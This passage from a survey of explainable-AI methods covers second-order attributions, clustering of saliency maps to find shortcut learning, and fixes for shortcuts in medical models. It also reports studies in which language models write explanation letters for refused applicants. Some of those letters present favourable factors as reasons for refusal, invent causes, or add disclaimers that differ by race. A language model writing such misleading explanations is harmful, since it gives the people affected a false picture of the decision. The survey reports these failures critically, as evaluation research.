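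Janizek and colleagues compared two networks on the review containing "not bad". DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model, rated the sentence positive with 98.2% confidence, and its interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A smaller convolutional network rated it negative with 97.6% confidence and had mostly negative interactions, such as "movie" with "bad". They offer this difference as one reason why DistilBERT is more accurate on film reviews, at 91% against 82%. But the colour scale in the published graphs runs to 0.4 for DistilBERT and only to 0.0015 for the other network. If the units are the same, the smaller network hardly combined words, and its interactions can't explain its rating. A direct check would be to add or remove "not" in many reviews and compare how the two networks' ratings change.

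The leukaemia example is stronger. A network predicts how well a pair of drugs works on a patient's cancer cells, using 12,362 samples with 1,235 features. The drug Venetoclax was the most important feature, but its score varied a lot from sample to sample. Integrated Hessians traced part of this variation to the other drug in the pair, and found a strong negative interaction between Venetoclax and Artemisinin. External data showed the same effect (p = 0.0002). So the second attribution helped explain variation that the first only showed. The agreement with external data is good evidence that the explanation reflects the network, because an unrelated explanation would be unlikely to pick out a real effect. However, this evidence covers only one pair of drugs. Janizek and colleagues also warn that such interactions are causal for the model but not necessarily for the biology.

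### When an interaction leaks into individual scores

For some simple functions, the diagonal entry is not the effect a feature has by itself. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, use the example

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_1 x_2^2$$

The output is 5 at the input (1, 2) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). It is 1 when only $x_1$ has its actual value and 0 when only $x_2$ does, so $x_1$ has a separate effect of 1 and $x_2$ has none. The remaining 4 appears only when both features have their actual values, so it is their interaction.

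Integrated gradients score the two features 2.33 and 2.67, and Shapley values score them 3 and 2. The two methods rank the features in opposite order, and a reader can't tell why from the scores alone.

The integrated-gradients score of $x_1$, as a function of the input, is $x_1 + x_1x_2^2/3$. Integrated Hessians moves both features together from the baseline to the input and divides the resulting score of 2.33 between them. The second term is 1.33 at the input and zero whenever $x_1$ is zero, so the method assigns a third of it, 0.44, to $x_1$. This makes the main effect of $x_1$ 1.44 instead of 1. The error is larger for $x_2$, which has no effect alone but receives a main effect of 1.78. Less than half of the interaction of 4 remains in the entries for the pair.

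Baniecki and colleagues call this leakage, and cite theoretical work on it by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn. The rows still add up to 2.33 and 2.67, so leakage is consistent with everything Janizek and colleagues proved, but correct totals don't guarantee that each part is what its name suggests.

### Holding one feature fixed

The Metagame avoids leakage by keeping feature $i$ at its actual value while the other features vary. It treats the score of $i$ as the payoff of a game in which the other features are the players. If $S$ is a group of these players, the payoff is

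$$\nu_i(S) = \phi_i(S \cup \{i\})$$

which is the score that feature $i$ gets when every feature outside $S$, except $i$ itself, is at its baseline value. The contribution of $j$ to the score of $i$, called a meta-attribution, is the Shapley value of $j$ in this game:

$$\varphi_{j \to i} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{1}{(d-1)\binom{d-2}{|S|}}\Big[\phi_i(S \cup \{i, j\}) - \phi_i(S \cup \{i\})\Big]$$

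As before, $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The formula averages the change in the score of $i$ when $j$ joins, over all orders of the $d-1$ players. The separate effect $\varphi_{i \to i}$ is the score of $i$ when all the others are at the baseline. Shapley values always divide up the whole gain from no players to all of them, so

$$\phi_i = \varphi_{i \to i} + \sum_{j \neq i} \varphi_{j \to i}$$

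Integrated Hessians has this sum property too. The two methods differ in whether feature $i$ moves.

In the example, the integrated-gradients score of $x_1$ is 1 at (1, 0) and 2.33 at (1, 2), so $x_2$ contributed 1.33. The score of $x_2$ is 0 at (0, 2) and 2.67 at (1, 2), so all 2.67 comes from $x_1$. The same comparison works for any attribution method that can run on an input with some features masked.

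| Method | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone | From $x_2$ to the score of $x_1$ | From $x_1$ to the score of $x_2$ | First-order scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.44 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 2.33 and 2.67 |
| Shapley value applied to itself | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 and 2 |
| Metagame on integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2.33 and 2.67 |
| Metagame on Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 and 2 |
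| Metagame on gradient × input | 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 5 and 8 |

The Metagame versions of integrated gradients and Shapley values both recover the separate effects of 1 and 0 and leave an interaction of 4. Integrated gradients put a third of this interaction in the score of $x_1$ and two thirds in the score of $x_2$, while Shapley values split it equally. The two methods therefore differ only in how they divide the interaction, which is a matter of convention that no experiment on the function could settle.

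That explains why the two explanations differ, but it adds less about the function itself. Anyone can calculate 5 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 4 by running the function at the four combinations of baseline and actual values, without an attribution method. The general form of this calculation is the Möbius transform, which *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) extends to functions of continuous inputs. For $d$ features it has $2^d$ terms, more than a million when $d$ is 20, so people need a summary. Applied to Shapley values, the Metagame gives a summary that already existed. Baniecki and colleagues prove that each meta-attribution is then exactly half of the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, an earlier score for pairs, and is the same in both directions. With gradient methods the two directions can differ, as 1.33 and 2.67 do, but the difference depends on the attribution method as well as on the function.

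In the last row of the table, gradient × input multiplies each feature by its derivative, which gives scores of 5 and 8 although the output rises by only 5. The Metagame divides these scores exactly, and its interactions add up to 12, three times the true figure. The sum property therefore guarantees only that the second attribution is faithful to the first, and any error in the first carries over. A second attribution also does not resolve the impossibility theorems' example of two models with a single feature, because a single feature has nothing to interact with and keeps its first-order score.

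Baniecki and colleagues also tried the method on a small network that adds or subtracts two whole numbers between −9 and 9. They trained it to predict the average result when some of the input is hidden. A minus sign followed by a hidden number should have no effect on that average, because the hidden number is as likely to be negative as positive. Integrated Hessians still gave the minus sign a separate effect, while the Metagame assigned the separate effects correctly.

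### Matching words to parts of a picture

The clearest experimental gain is on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. Baniecki and colleagues put four photographs in a grid, for example a fish, a koala, a balloon and a laptop, and used some or all of those words as the caption. The explanation should link each word to the photograph of that object. They used ten combinations of objects, with 50 grids for each caption.

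The scoring rule comes from *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025). The score is the share of the total strength of links between words and image patches that comes from correct links. Positive links are correct if they connect a word with its own photograph, and negative links are correct if they connect it with a different one. A random explanation scores 0.25.

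In this version of the Metagame, the words are the players and the score of each image patch is the payoff. The program removes each possible group of words from the caption in turn, recomputes the saliency map each time, and calculates how much each word contributed to each patch's score. With four words there are only 16 possible captions, so the program can calculate the Shapley values exactly.

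| Explanation of CLIP | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Metagame on attention map | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Grad-ECLIP map | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Metagame on Grad-ECLIP map | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| FIxLIP (pairs) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| exCLIP (pairs) | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

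The attention map comes from the model's attention weights and their gradients, and Grad-ECLIP is another gradient-based map. exCLIP and FIxLIP, the 2025 paper's method, score pairs directly.

With four objects, the attention map scores 0.25, no better than chance, and its second-order version scores 0.90. But an ordinary map can't do this task however good it is, because it gives each patch a single value for all the words in the caption. A bright patch on the koala is correct for "koala" but wrong for "fish", "balloon" and "laptop". If the caption names $k$ objects and the map has no negative values, it can't score more than $1/k$, which is 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25 for one to four objects. The attention map's results are close to these limits, so its 0.25 isn't evidence that it marked the wrong patches. Negative values can raise the limit, but ordinary Shapley values still scored only 0.37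 with four objects in the 2025 study, which used a different version of CLIP.

Comparing the Metagame with other methods that score pairs is therefore more informative, and its advantage over them is smaller. It scored 0.90, against 0.86 for exCLIP and 0.79 for FIxLIP, both of which take much longer to compute. On MetaCLIP-2, a larger model, the Metagame version of the attention map and exCLIP both scored 0.86.

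A simpler way to get a map for each word is to give the model one word at a time. The one-object results suggest how well this would work, because each of the ten combinations starts with a different object. One-word attention maps scored 0.77 for CLIP and 0.84 for MetaCLIP-2, against 0.90 and 0.86 for the Metagame with four words. Much of the improvement over 0.25 therefore comes from asking about each word separately. For one version of the SigLIP-2 model, one-word maps from a third method scored 0.89, slightly above the 0.86 that its Metagame version reached with four words. The Metagame should have a greater advantage when words change each other's meaning, as in "hot dog", where separate maps for "hot" and "dog" would miss the meaning of the phrase.

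The scoring rule also assumes that CLIP matches words and photographs correctly. If CLIP confused the koala with the fish, a faithful explanation would reveal the confusion and get a low score. High scores therefore suggest that both the model and the method work, while a low score could result from an error in either.

### Language models and image generators

There is much less evidence for language models. Baniecki and colleagues applied the Metagame to AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for language models, on eight versions of Google's Gemma 3. They used 21 prompts and marked the pairs of tokens (words or parts of words) they expected to interact. One prompt was a question about whether a recipe with "honey butter" suits a vegan guest. AttnLRP ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest, and the Metagame added strong interactions between "honey" and "butter" and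 between "is" and "vegan".

They counted how many of the marked pairs appeared among the strongest interactions. This tests whether the explanation agrees with human expectations, but a model may combine words in ways that nobody expects. The comparison also favours the Metagame. To score a pair from AttnLRP alone, they added the two tokens' signed scores, so a pair with +3 and −3 got zero. They chose this rule deliberately, because a first-order method misses such pairs. They call this part of the paper a qualitative showcase of a few prompts and say that a rigorous comparison would need to measure faithfulness.

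A third set of experiments used FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text. A method called ConceptAttention makes a heatmap for each concept, such as "cat", but the heatmap changes when someone adds other concepts to the list. Baniecki and colleagues used Shapley values to average each heatmap over all possible lists. On photographs that contain several objects, the share of object pixels with the right label rose from 61% to 80% in one collection and from 57% to 71% in another. Outlining objects better is useful, but it doesn't test whether the heatmap reflects how FLUX.1 generates a picture. The method also departs from the Metagame's definition, because the concept being explained is itself a player. Part of the gain may come from averaging the model's internal scores before converting them to proportions, whereas ConceptAttention averages them after converting.

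### Four hundred numbers for twenty tokens

A second layer of attribution turns $d$ scores into $d^2$. A prompt of 20 tokens has 20 first-order scores and 400 second-order ones, of which 20 are separate effects and 380 are contributions from one token to another. Ignoring the direction of these contributions reduces the 380 to 190 pairs, but the number of pairs still grows quadratically with the number of tokens. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues give the example of a CLIP model whose 196 image patches and 30 text tokens form 25,425 pairs.

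To keep this manageable, they suggest calculating interactions only among the 72 tokens with the highest first-order scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs. But this can discard the pairs for which a second layer is most useful. In the hallway lamp example, both switches score zero when both are up, so the filter would drop them before anyone could discover that they cancel out. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, instead divide the features into groups whose members significantly interact and give each group one score. This shortens the list, but the reader can no longer see how a group's score divides among its members.

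The second layer also depends on the choice of baseline. In the worked function, suppose the baseline for $x_2$ is 1 instead of 0. The output at the baseline (0, 1) is still 0, but $x_1$ alone now raises it to 2. The separate effect of $x_1$ is therefore 2 and the interaction is 3, although neither the function nor the input has changed. The "true" separate effect, against which Baniecki and colleagues measure leakage, therefore also depends on the baseline. Janizek and colleagues recommend averaging over many baselines from the training data when there is no natural one. In the CLIP experiments, Baniecki and colleagues compared three ways of removing words, and the scores changed by at most 0.05. They add that each way of masking defines a different game and therefore a different question.

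They also concede that second-order explanations increase the "cognitive burden for the user", and they report no user study. *shapiq* (2024), which presents a software library for calculating interactions, warns that information overload could make people misread such explanations. *FINCH* (2025) tested a different display of interactions on people with a lot of machine learning experience. The participants quickly understood how it showed a single feature, but found the interaction effects the hardest part.

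*MultiViz* (2022), a tool for models that combine several kinds of input, such as text and images, comes closest to testing usefulness. In its user study, people tried to predict the model's output. Some saw only which parts of each input mattered, while others also saw interactions between the inputs. The study had 15 users and three datasets. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that on two of the datasets, each added stage of the display made the users' predictions more accurate and more consistent. That is encouraging for interactions in general, although MultiViz computes them differently from Integrated Hessians and the Metagame. However, the highlights were computed for the same prediction that users had to guess, so the added ones may have helped by revealing the answer.

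## Searching many saliency maps for shared patterns

A second-order attribution turns one map into hundreds of numbers about the same input, whereas other methods sort thousands of maps into a few groups. Grouping can reveal faults that people miss when they look at maps one by one, because a model's shortcut shows up only on inputs that contain the cue it relies on. If one photograph in five contains the cue, someone who looks at three maps at random has a 51% chance (0.8³) of missing it.

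Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, proposed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find shortcuts, where a model gets the right answer from an irrelevant cue. Researchers now name such models after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.

### How the clustering works

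SpRAy starts by using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to make a map for every image of a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank each map to a 20 × 20 grid by adding up the scores in each cell. They then built a graph by linking each map to the few maps most similar to it.

Let $W$ be a table with a 1 for every linked pair of maps and a 0 elsewhere, and let $D$ have each map's number of links on its diagonal. The table $L = D - W$ is the graph's Laplacian. Its eigenvalues are the numbers $\lambda$ for which $Lv = \lambda v$ for some list $v$ with one value per map. If we scale $v$ so that its squares add up to 1, then

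$$\lambda = \sum_{i,j\ \text{linked}} (v_i - v_j)^2$$

with each linked pair counted once. An eigenvalue is therefore zero only if linked maps always have the same value, and the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate groups.

Suppose six maps form two groups of three, with every map linked to the others in its group. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding one link between the groups changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56, but the jump after the second one still suggests two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues look for such a jump, called an eigengap, in a version of $L$ adjusted to make classes of different sizes comparable. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns the maps to groups, and a person looks at the maps and photographs in each group. None of these steps requires running the base model again after the maps are made.

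### A tag on horses and a border around aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier on Pascal VOC 2007, a long-standing benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small patches of the image and applies a linear model to the summary. The two had almost the same average precision on horses, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

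The Fisher vector maps for horses fell into four groups. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other parts of a show-jumping scene. In the other two, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones, it lay on a photographer's source tag near the bottom of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. Neither the photographs nor the deep network's maps separated into clear groups like these, so the grouping reflected something about the Fisher vector classifier and not just the look of the pictures.

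To check, the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the deep network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse".

The researchers already knew about the tag from looking at individual maps, so the horse images were a test of SpRAy with a known answer. But SpRAy also found a pattern they had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand. A group of aeroplane maps had relevance on the top and bottom borders, where the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the edge pixels because the deep network accepts only square images.

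Lapuschkin and colleagues then made the images square in other ways. A border of random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, but this is weak evidence by itself because noise may disturb a network for many reasons. A plain border in a random colour lowered the score less, and a sky-blue one lowered it less still. On photographs without aeroplanes, adding a plain border of a fitting colour raised the aeroplane score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. So the network had learned to treat a plain, sky-like border as a sign of an aeroplane, although they say it did not mainly depend on such borders.

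The clustering gave the researchers a reason to experiment with the padding, and they found that it affected the answer. They did no such experiment with the hurdles. Both classifiers recognised horses more often when there was a hurdle in the picture. From the maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdle itself, while the deep network used the horse and rider in mid-jump. That is plausible, but painting out the hurdles would be a more direct test. They also interpreted the growing relevance of the tunnel in Breakout as a sign of strategy. Atrey and colleagues later tested this kind of inference by moving the bricks.

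*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) shows why the intervention is necessary. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish horses from zebras, with a watermark on varying proportions of the training images. For each classifier, they ranked 12 kinds of image segment by attribution and averaged the ranks over many maps. With a quarter of the images watermarked, the watermark's average rank was about 2.3, but accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between test images with and without the mark. At the highest proportion, its rank was about 1.5 and the difference was 50 points, because the classifier called every unmarked animal a horse. The maps could therefore reveal the problem early, when accuracy barely showed it. But the rank changed little while the accuracy gap grew about fourteenfold, so rank is a poor guide to how much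 a model depends on the mark.

### Splitting a map by internal channel

SpRAy groups maps by where the relevance lies, so it doesn't show what the model recognised there. A bright patch on a bird's head could reflect the head's colour, its shape or the eye. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by splitting one map into several.

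In ordinary LRP, a unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes part of it back to each of its inputs $i$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what $i$ contributed to the activation of $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum of all such contributions. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) uses the same rule, but at a chosen layer it sets the relevance of all channels except one to zero. A channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. The relevance that still reaches the pixels forms the map for that channel. If a score of 10 passes through only two channels, 6 through one and 4 through the other, CRP gives two maps whose values sum to 6 and 4. Adding the two maps gives the ordinary map.

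CRP provides example images to help people work out what a channel detects. Achtibat and colleagues choose images in which the channel was most relevant to the prediction, rather than the usual ones that activate it most strongly, because a channel can be active without affecting the answer. In one network, several channels responded to some kind of button. For pictures of remote controls, the channels for round buttons counted in favour of the correct label and the channel for keyboard layouts counted against it, contributions that an ordinary map would have merged. For laptops it was nearly the reverse.

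Achtibat and colleagues also examined a photograph of a safe, in which the ordinary map highlighted a watermark. They switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another. The channels had helped the network recognise the safe, but it could still do so without them, so the watermark mattered less than it appeared to on the map. They then searched for other images in which one of these channels mattered, and found similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The same channel also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs, so removing it could make the network worse at recognising other things.

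In a user study, Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one that used a thick black border as a cue and one that did not. They recruited 25 people for each explanation method through Amazon Mechanical Turk, showed them explanations for images with the border, and asked whether the border had affected the prediction. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
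|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw CRP were significantly more accurate than those who saw any other method, including plain LRP. The comparison with plain LRP is a fair test of the added layer, because the LRP group saw only the kind of map that CRP splits. We can't tell from it whether the splitting or the example images helped. People with CRP also wrongly blamed the border in 27% of the cases where it had no effect, and they rated CRP the least clear of the explanations. Those with integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, although they did little better than guessing.

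The participants knew that the border was the suspected fault, so the study shows that CRP can help people check a suspicion. It does not show that CRP would help them notice a shortcut nobody had mentioned.

### Recognising a network by its maps

Patterns across many maps do not necessarily show how a model reaches its answers. *Saliency Maps Contain Network "Fingerprints"* (2022) reports that "secondary" networks trained on saliency maps from several "primary" networks learned to tell which primary network had produced a map. This worked for several saliency methods and two types of primary network.

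The result is evidence that the maps depend on the network, since nobody could tell the networks apart if their maps were all alike. Randomisation tests also check for this kind of dependence. But the part of the map that identifies a network may have nothing to do with horses or aeroplanes. Woerl (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, reports that image gradients can contain a lot of noise from training. Two networks that started from different random weights might therefore produce distinguishable maps even if they relied on the same features.

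A secondary network outputs only a label, such as "network 3". To get an explanation from it, someone would have to find out which marks it uses, form a hypothesis about what they reveal, and test the hypothesis on the primary network. SpRAy's groups led to such hypotheses because people could see a tag or a border in them.

### Who judges the groups, and what a search misses

Lapuschkin and colleagues call SpRAy semi-automated, which is more accurate than their statement elsewhere that it summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". The algorithm only groups similar maps. The researchers supplied the description "horse and rider", and they decided that a rider was acceptable evidence for a horse and a source tag was not. CRP depends on people in the same way, since Achtibat and colleagues named channels such as "red spot" from their impression of the example images.

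*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) argues that clustering provides no hypothesis test for a whole dataset. It proposes dividing images into blocks, ranking the blocks by attribution, and using permutation tests to compare the rankings of different models. The tests show how surprising a difference is, but someone still has to interpret the block that stands out.

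Clustering works best when a shortcut affects some of the images and always appears in the same place. A strategy that a model applies to nearly all images of a class may not form a separate group. For example, the Fisher vector classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain background in the upper half of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that the eigenvalues did not show this clearly, and that they noticed it only when they looked more closely at a plot of the maps. A colour cast over the whole image is also difficult to find, because its relevance may overlap with the object's. No search can find a cue that is absent from the images it covers.

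Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy under harder conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. In an easy example, where half of the handwritten zeros were red, the maps formed two clear groups, one for recognition by colour and one for recognition by shape. But SpRAy worked less well when the features were complex or when very few images broke the link between the shortcut and the label. Delzer and Bender suggest clustering relevance from deeper layers, where features that overlap in the picture may be easier to separate.

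Other recent searches have found shortcuts in medical and brain data. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans and traces a shortcut to skull-stripping, which removes the skull from a scan before analysis. As with the padded aeroplanes, preparing the images introduced the fault. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) compares attribution maps for models of EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp. The patterns recurred across training runs, but sometimes with all the signs reversed, so averaging signed maps across runs could cancel out a real pattern.

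### Repairing what the search finds

Once people have found a shortcut, they need to know which images contain it, and labelling thousands of medical images by hand takes experts a long time. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, start with a few images that a search has flagged, such as chest X-rays that show a pacemaker. From these they estimate a direction $h$ in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the artefact. Every other image $x$, with activations $a(x)$, then gets a score:

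$$s(x) = h^\top a(x)$$

A high score suggests that the artefact is present. People check the highest-scoring images and correct the labels, and the program estimates the direction again. Applying LRP to the score can then show where the pacemaker is. Pahde and colleagues report that they found and reduced shortcuts this way in four medical datasets, covering skin lesions, the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings.

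One way to repair the network using such a direction is to insert a step that replaces the artefact's part of the activations with its average value in clean images. Suppose an image has internal values (5, 2), only the first reflects a watermark, and that value averages 1 in clean images. The step changes the values to (1, 2), so the watermark no longer affects later layers. But it makes this change for every image and every class. If the first value also carries information about the object, the repair removes some of that too. RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with a penalty for responding to the direction, and can limit the penalty to certain classes.

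Delzer and Bender compared both methods with counterfactual knowledge distillation, which doesn't need a search through saliency maps. Suppose a face classifier relies on a watermark to recognise smiles. A program changes a picture of an unsmiling person as little as possible until the classifier classifies it as "smiling". If only the watermark has changed, a teacher labels the new picture "not smiling" and adds it to the training data. Once enough such pictures have been added, the watermark no longer predicts the label.

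This method improved performance on new data most consistently. Repairs based on explanations also generally did better than two standard methods that don't use explanations. Bender helped develop the most consistent method, so the study is not a fully independent test of it. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, though experimenters can substitute a model that already gives the right answers.

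All the other methods in the comparison need labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried these methods with both the true labels and labels from SpRAy, and they describe SpRAy's difficulties as a practical obstacle to using them. They also found it hard to tell which repair had worked best when the validation data had the same bias as the training data. If almost every smiling face in both datasets has a bold watermark, only a handful of images can show whether the classifier has stopped using it.

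## Turning attribution scores into written explanations

In SpRAy, a researcher has to describe what a group of saliency maps has in common. For a decision about one person, such as a refused loan, a language model can write an explanation from the attribution scores.

### One loan applicant, step by step

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* follows a single applicant through the whole process. The base model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and was trained on 800 German loan applications from the 1970s. It gave this applicant a 70% probability of being a bad credit risk, above the researchers' limit of 25%, so the application failed.

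The next step is to compute Shapley values for that prediction. The three largest were for the loan's length (48 months), the applicant's checking account balance (0 to 200 Deutschmarks) and a credit history listed as "critical/other credits". The first two raised the predicted risk, while the credit history lowered it despite its bad-sounding label.

A program then writes a prompt for the language model that describes the dataset and briefly explains how to read a SHAP value. The prompt lists all the applicant's details next to averages for approved applicants, along with the predicted probability and the 25% limit. It gives scores for only the top three features. The language model must explain the probability, the decision, the part each of these features played, and what the applicant should do next. It has 250 words and may not quote any score.

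Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a letter with the three features in the right order and with the right values and directions, so it passed all the study's accuracy checks. But the letter also makes claims that the table can't support, such as that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion" and so raised concerns about repayment. A random forest only compares numbers with cut-offs. The language model supplied the reason from its general knowledge of lending. That reason may well be why the pattern exists in the data, but the scores don't show that.

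The letter recommends a loan closer to 18 months, the average among approved applicants, as the most effective step. That is a prediction about the base model, and the Shapley value for 48 months doesn't determine what the forest would output at 18. Anyone with access to the forest could test the prediction by changing 48 to 18 and rerunning it, but the pipeline has no such step. The letter also suggests borrowing less, because the 5,096 marks requested are nearly double the average. The amount wasn't among the top three features, so the language model had no score to show whether it had counted against the applicant.

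The written explanation also leaves out some information. Without the numbers, the applicant can't tell whether the loan's length mattered slightly more than the account balance or ten times as much.

### Favourable features presented as risks

Four other language models wrote letters from the same kind of prompt, and some of them often misread values like that credit history. The study covered 400 people with unfavourable predictions, 100 each from datasets on loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admission. Sign accuracy, the share of top features for which the letter gives the right direction, was 98.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 94.4% for GPT-4.1 and 71.2% for GPT-4o mini.

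In 86% of the sign errors, a feature that had helped the person appeared as a reason for the refusal. The researchers call such statements "plausible falsehoods". The smaller models produced them for about 51% to 59% of favourable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for about 3%.

These errors can affect one group more than another even if the language model doesn't use group membership. In the data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience counted in the employee's favour in every case. GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, with the explanation that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. In the sample, 53% of the women and 26% of the men had one to five years of experience. As a result, GPT-4o mini gave the correct direction for the most important feature for 37% of the women and 70% of the men.

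To find the cause, the researchers generated narratives with attributes such as sex and age in the prompt, without them, and with one of them swapped. The base models had never used these attributes. When the prompt presented young employees as older, accuracy on the top feature fell only slightly, from 34% to 32%. For employees who really were older, it was 67%. So the errors came from the employees' other details, not the age label.

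The language models made a different kind of error when the scores didn't explain the decision. The researchers assigned remedial classes to any student with at least a 10% predicted probability of failing. For a third of the students in the sample, all three top features pointed towards passing. An accurate letter could have mentioned the low threshold, which was in the prompt. Instead, Ministral 14B and Mistral Large described favourable features as risks, with sentences such as "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" for students who had never failed a class.

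Race and health also affected the narratives. In the law school data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a disclaimer that race and gender had played no role to 38% of the narratives for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share fell to 10%. The disclaimer is true, but it leaves less room for other details. With race in the prompt, narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three, against 28.0% without it. GPT-4o mini did worse, telling some students in poor health that their health affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the model hadn't used it.

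Leaving such attributes out of the prompt mostly prevents the disclaimers and the remarks about health, but not the sign errors. A more accurate language model mostly prevents the sign errors, but the disclaimers and remarks about health remain. Only the two most expensive models, with the attributes left out, showed no significant difference between groups, and a sample of 100 people per dataset can miss small differences.

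All these accuracy figures measure how faithfully the narratives report the SHAP tables. The researchers didn't rerun the base models to test the narratives' claims, and they left the study of how applicants understand the letters to later work.

### Correcting a narrative against its table

A program that compares a narrative with its table can also send the narrative back for revision, as in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*. A language model extracts the narrative's claims about each feature for the comparison. The model that wrote the narrative then gets a list of the features with errors and revises the narrative. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the number of narratives with at least one error fell from 30 in 100 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two.

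This result looks somewhat better than it is because the researchers generated the first drafts in four runs with another model and kept the worst run to leave more room for improvement. The same extraction step also guides the revisions and produces the final error count, so any error it misses is neither corrected nor counted. The researchers found cases where it reported errors in accurate narratives. They didn't search for errors it missed, which they consider rare based on an earlier study.

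They had expected the loop to work better if the feedback included the correct answer, but with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that version left 8 or 9 faulty narratives instead of 3. Each design ran only once on the 100 narratives, so the difference may be due to chance.

Adding another language model to improve the text's flow lowered rank accuracy on four of the five datasets. Such edits can remove information. In one draft, the father's job was the most influential factor and had "slightly" raised a student's chance of passing. The reviewing model suggested deleting "slightly" as a contradiction. The original sentence could have been correct, because the most influential factor can still have a small effect if all the effects are small.

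### A quoted sentence or a fluent one

A narrative can match its table perfectly without helping anyone predict what the base model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether explanations help with such predictions. The base models were three small language models that answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and each of the 1,204 test cases paired two questions about the same passage. A judge, the language model GPT-5 mini, was given the first question and the base model's answer, and predicted the base model's answer to the second question. Hong and Roth measured how much more often its prediction was exactly right when it was also given an explanation of the first answer.

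Most of the explanations came from an attribution method that alters parts of the passage and scores each sentence by its effect on the answer. It then scores the words in the highest-scoring sentence the same way. A fixed template put the result into words, for example by saying that the model relied mainly on a quoted sentence. In another condition, GPT-4o mini turned the same evidence into one fluent sentence and was told not to add facts. For comparison, the judge also saw reasoning that the base model had written before answering.

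| Explanation given to the judge | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with the top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Template with the top sentence and top word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Template with the top word only | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Fluent rewrite of the top sentence and word | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Base model's own reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

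The figures are percentage points. Hong and Roth conclude that fluency doesn't guarantee usefulness, but the rewriting changed the content as well as the style. In one example, the template quotes a sentence about the engineer Arthur Woolf, who invented a method to reduce heating and cooling in 1804 and patented his compound engine in 1805. The rewrite keeps the engine, the patent and 1805, which were needed for the first answer, but drops the method and 1804. If the second question is about 1804, only the template contains the answer.

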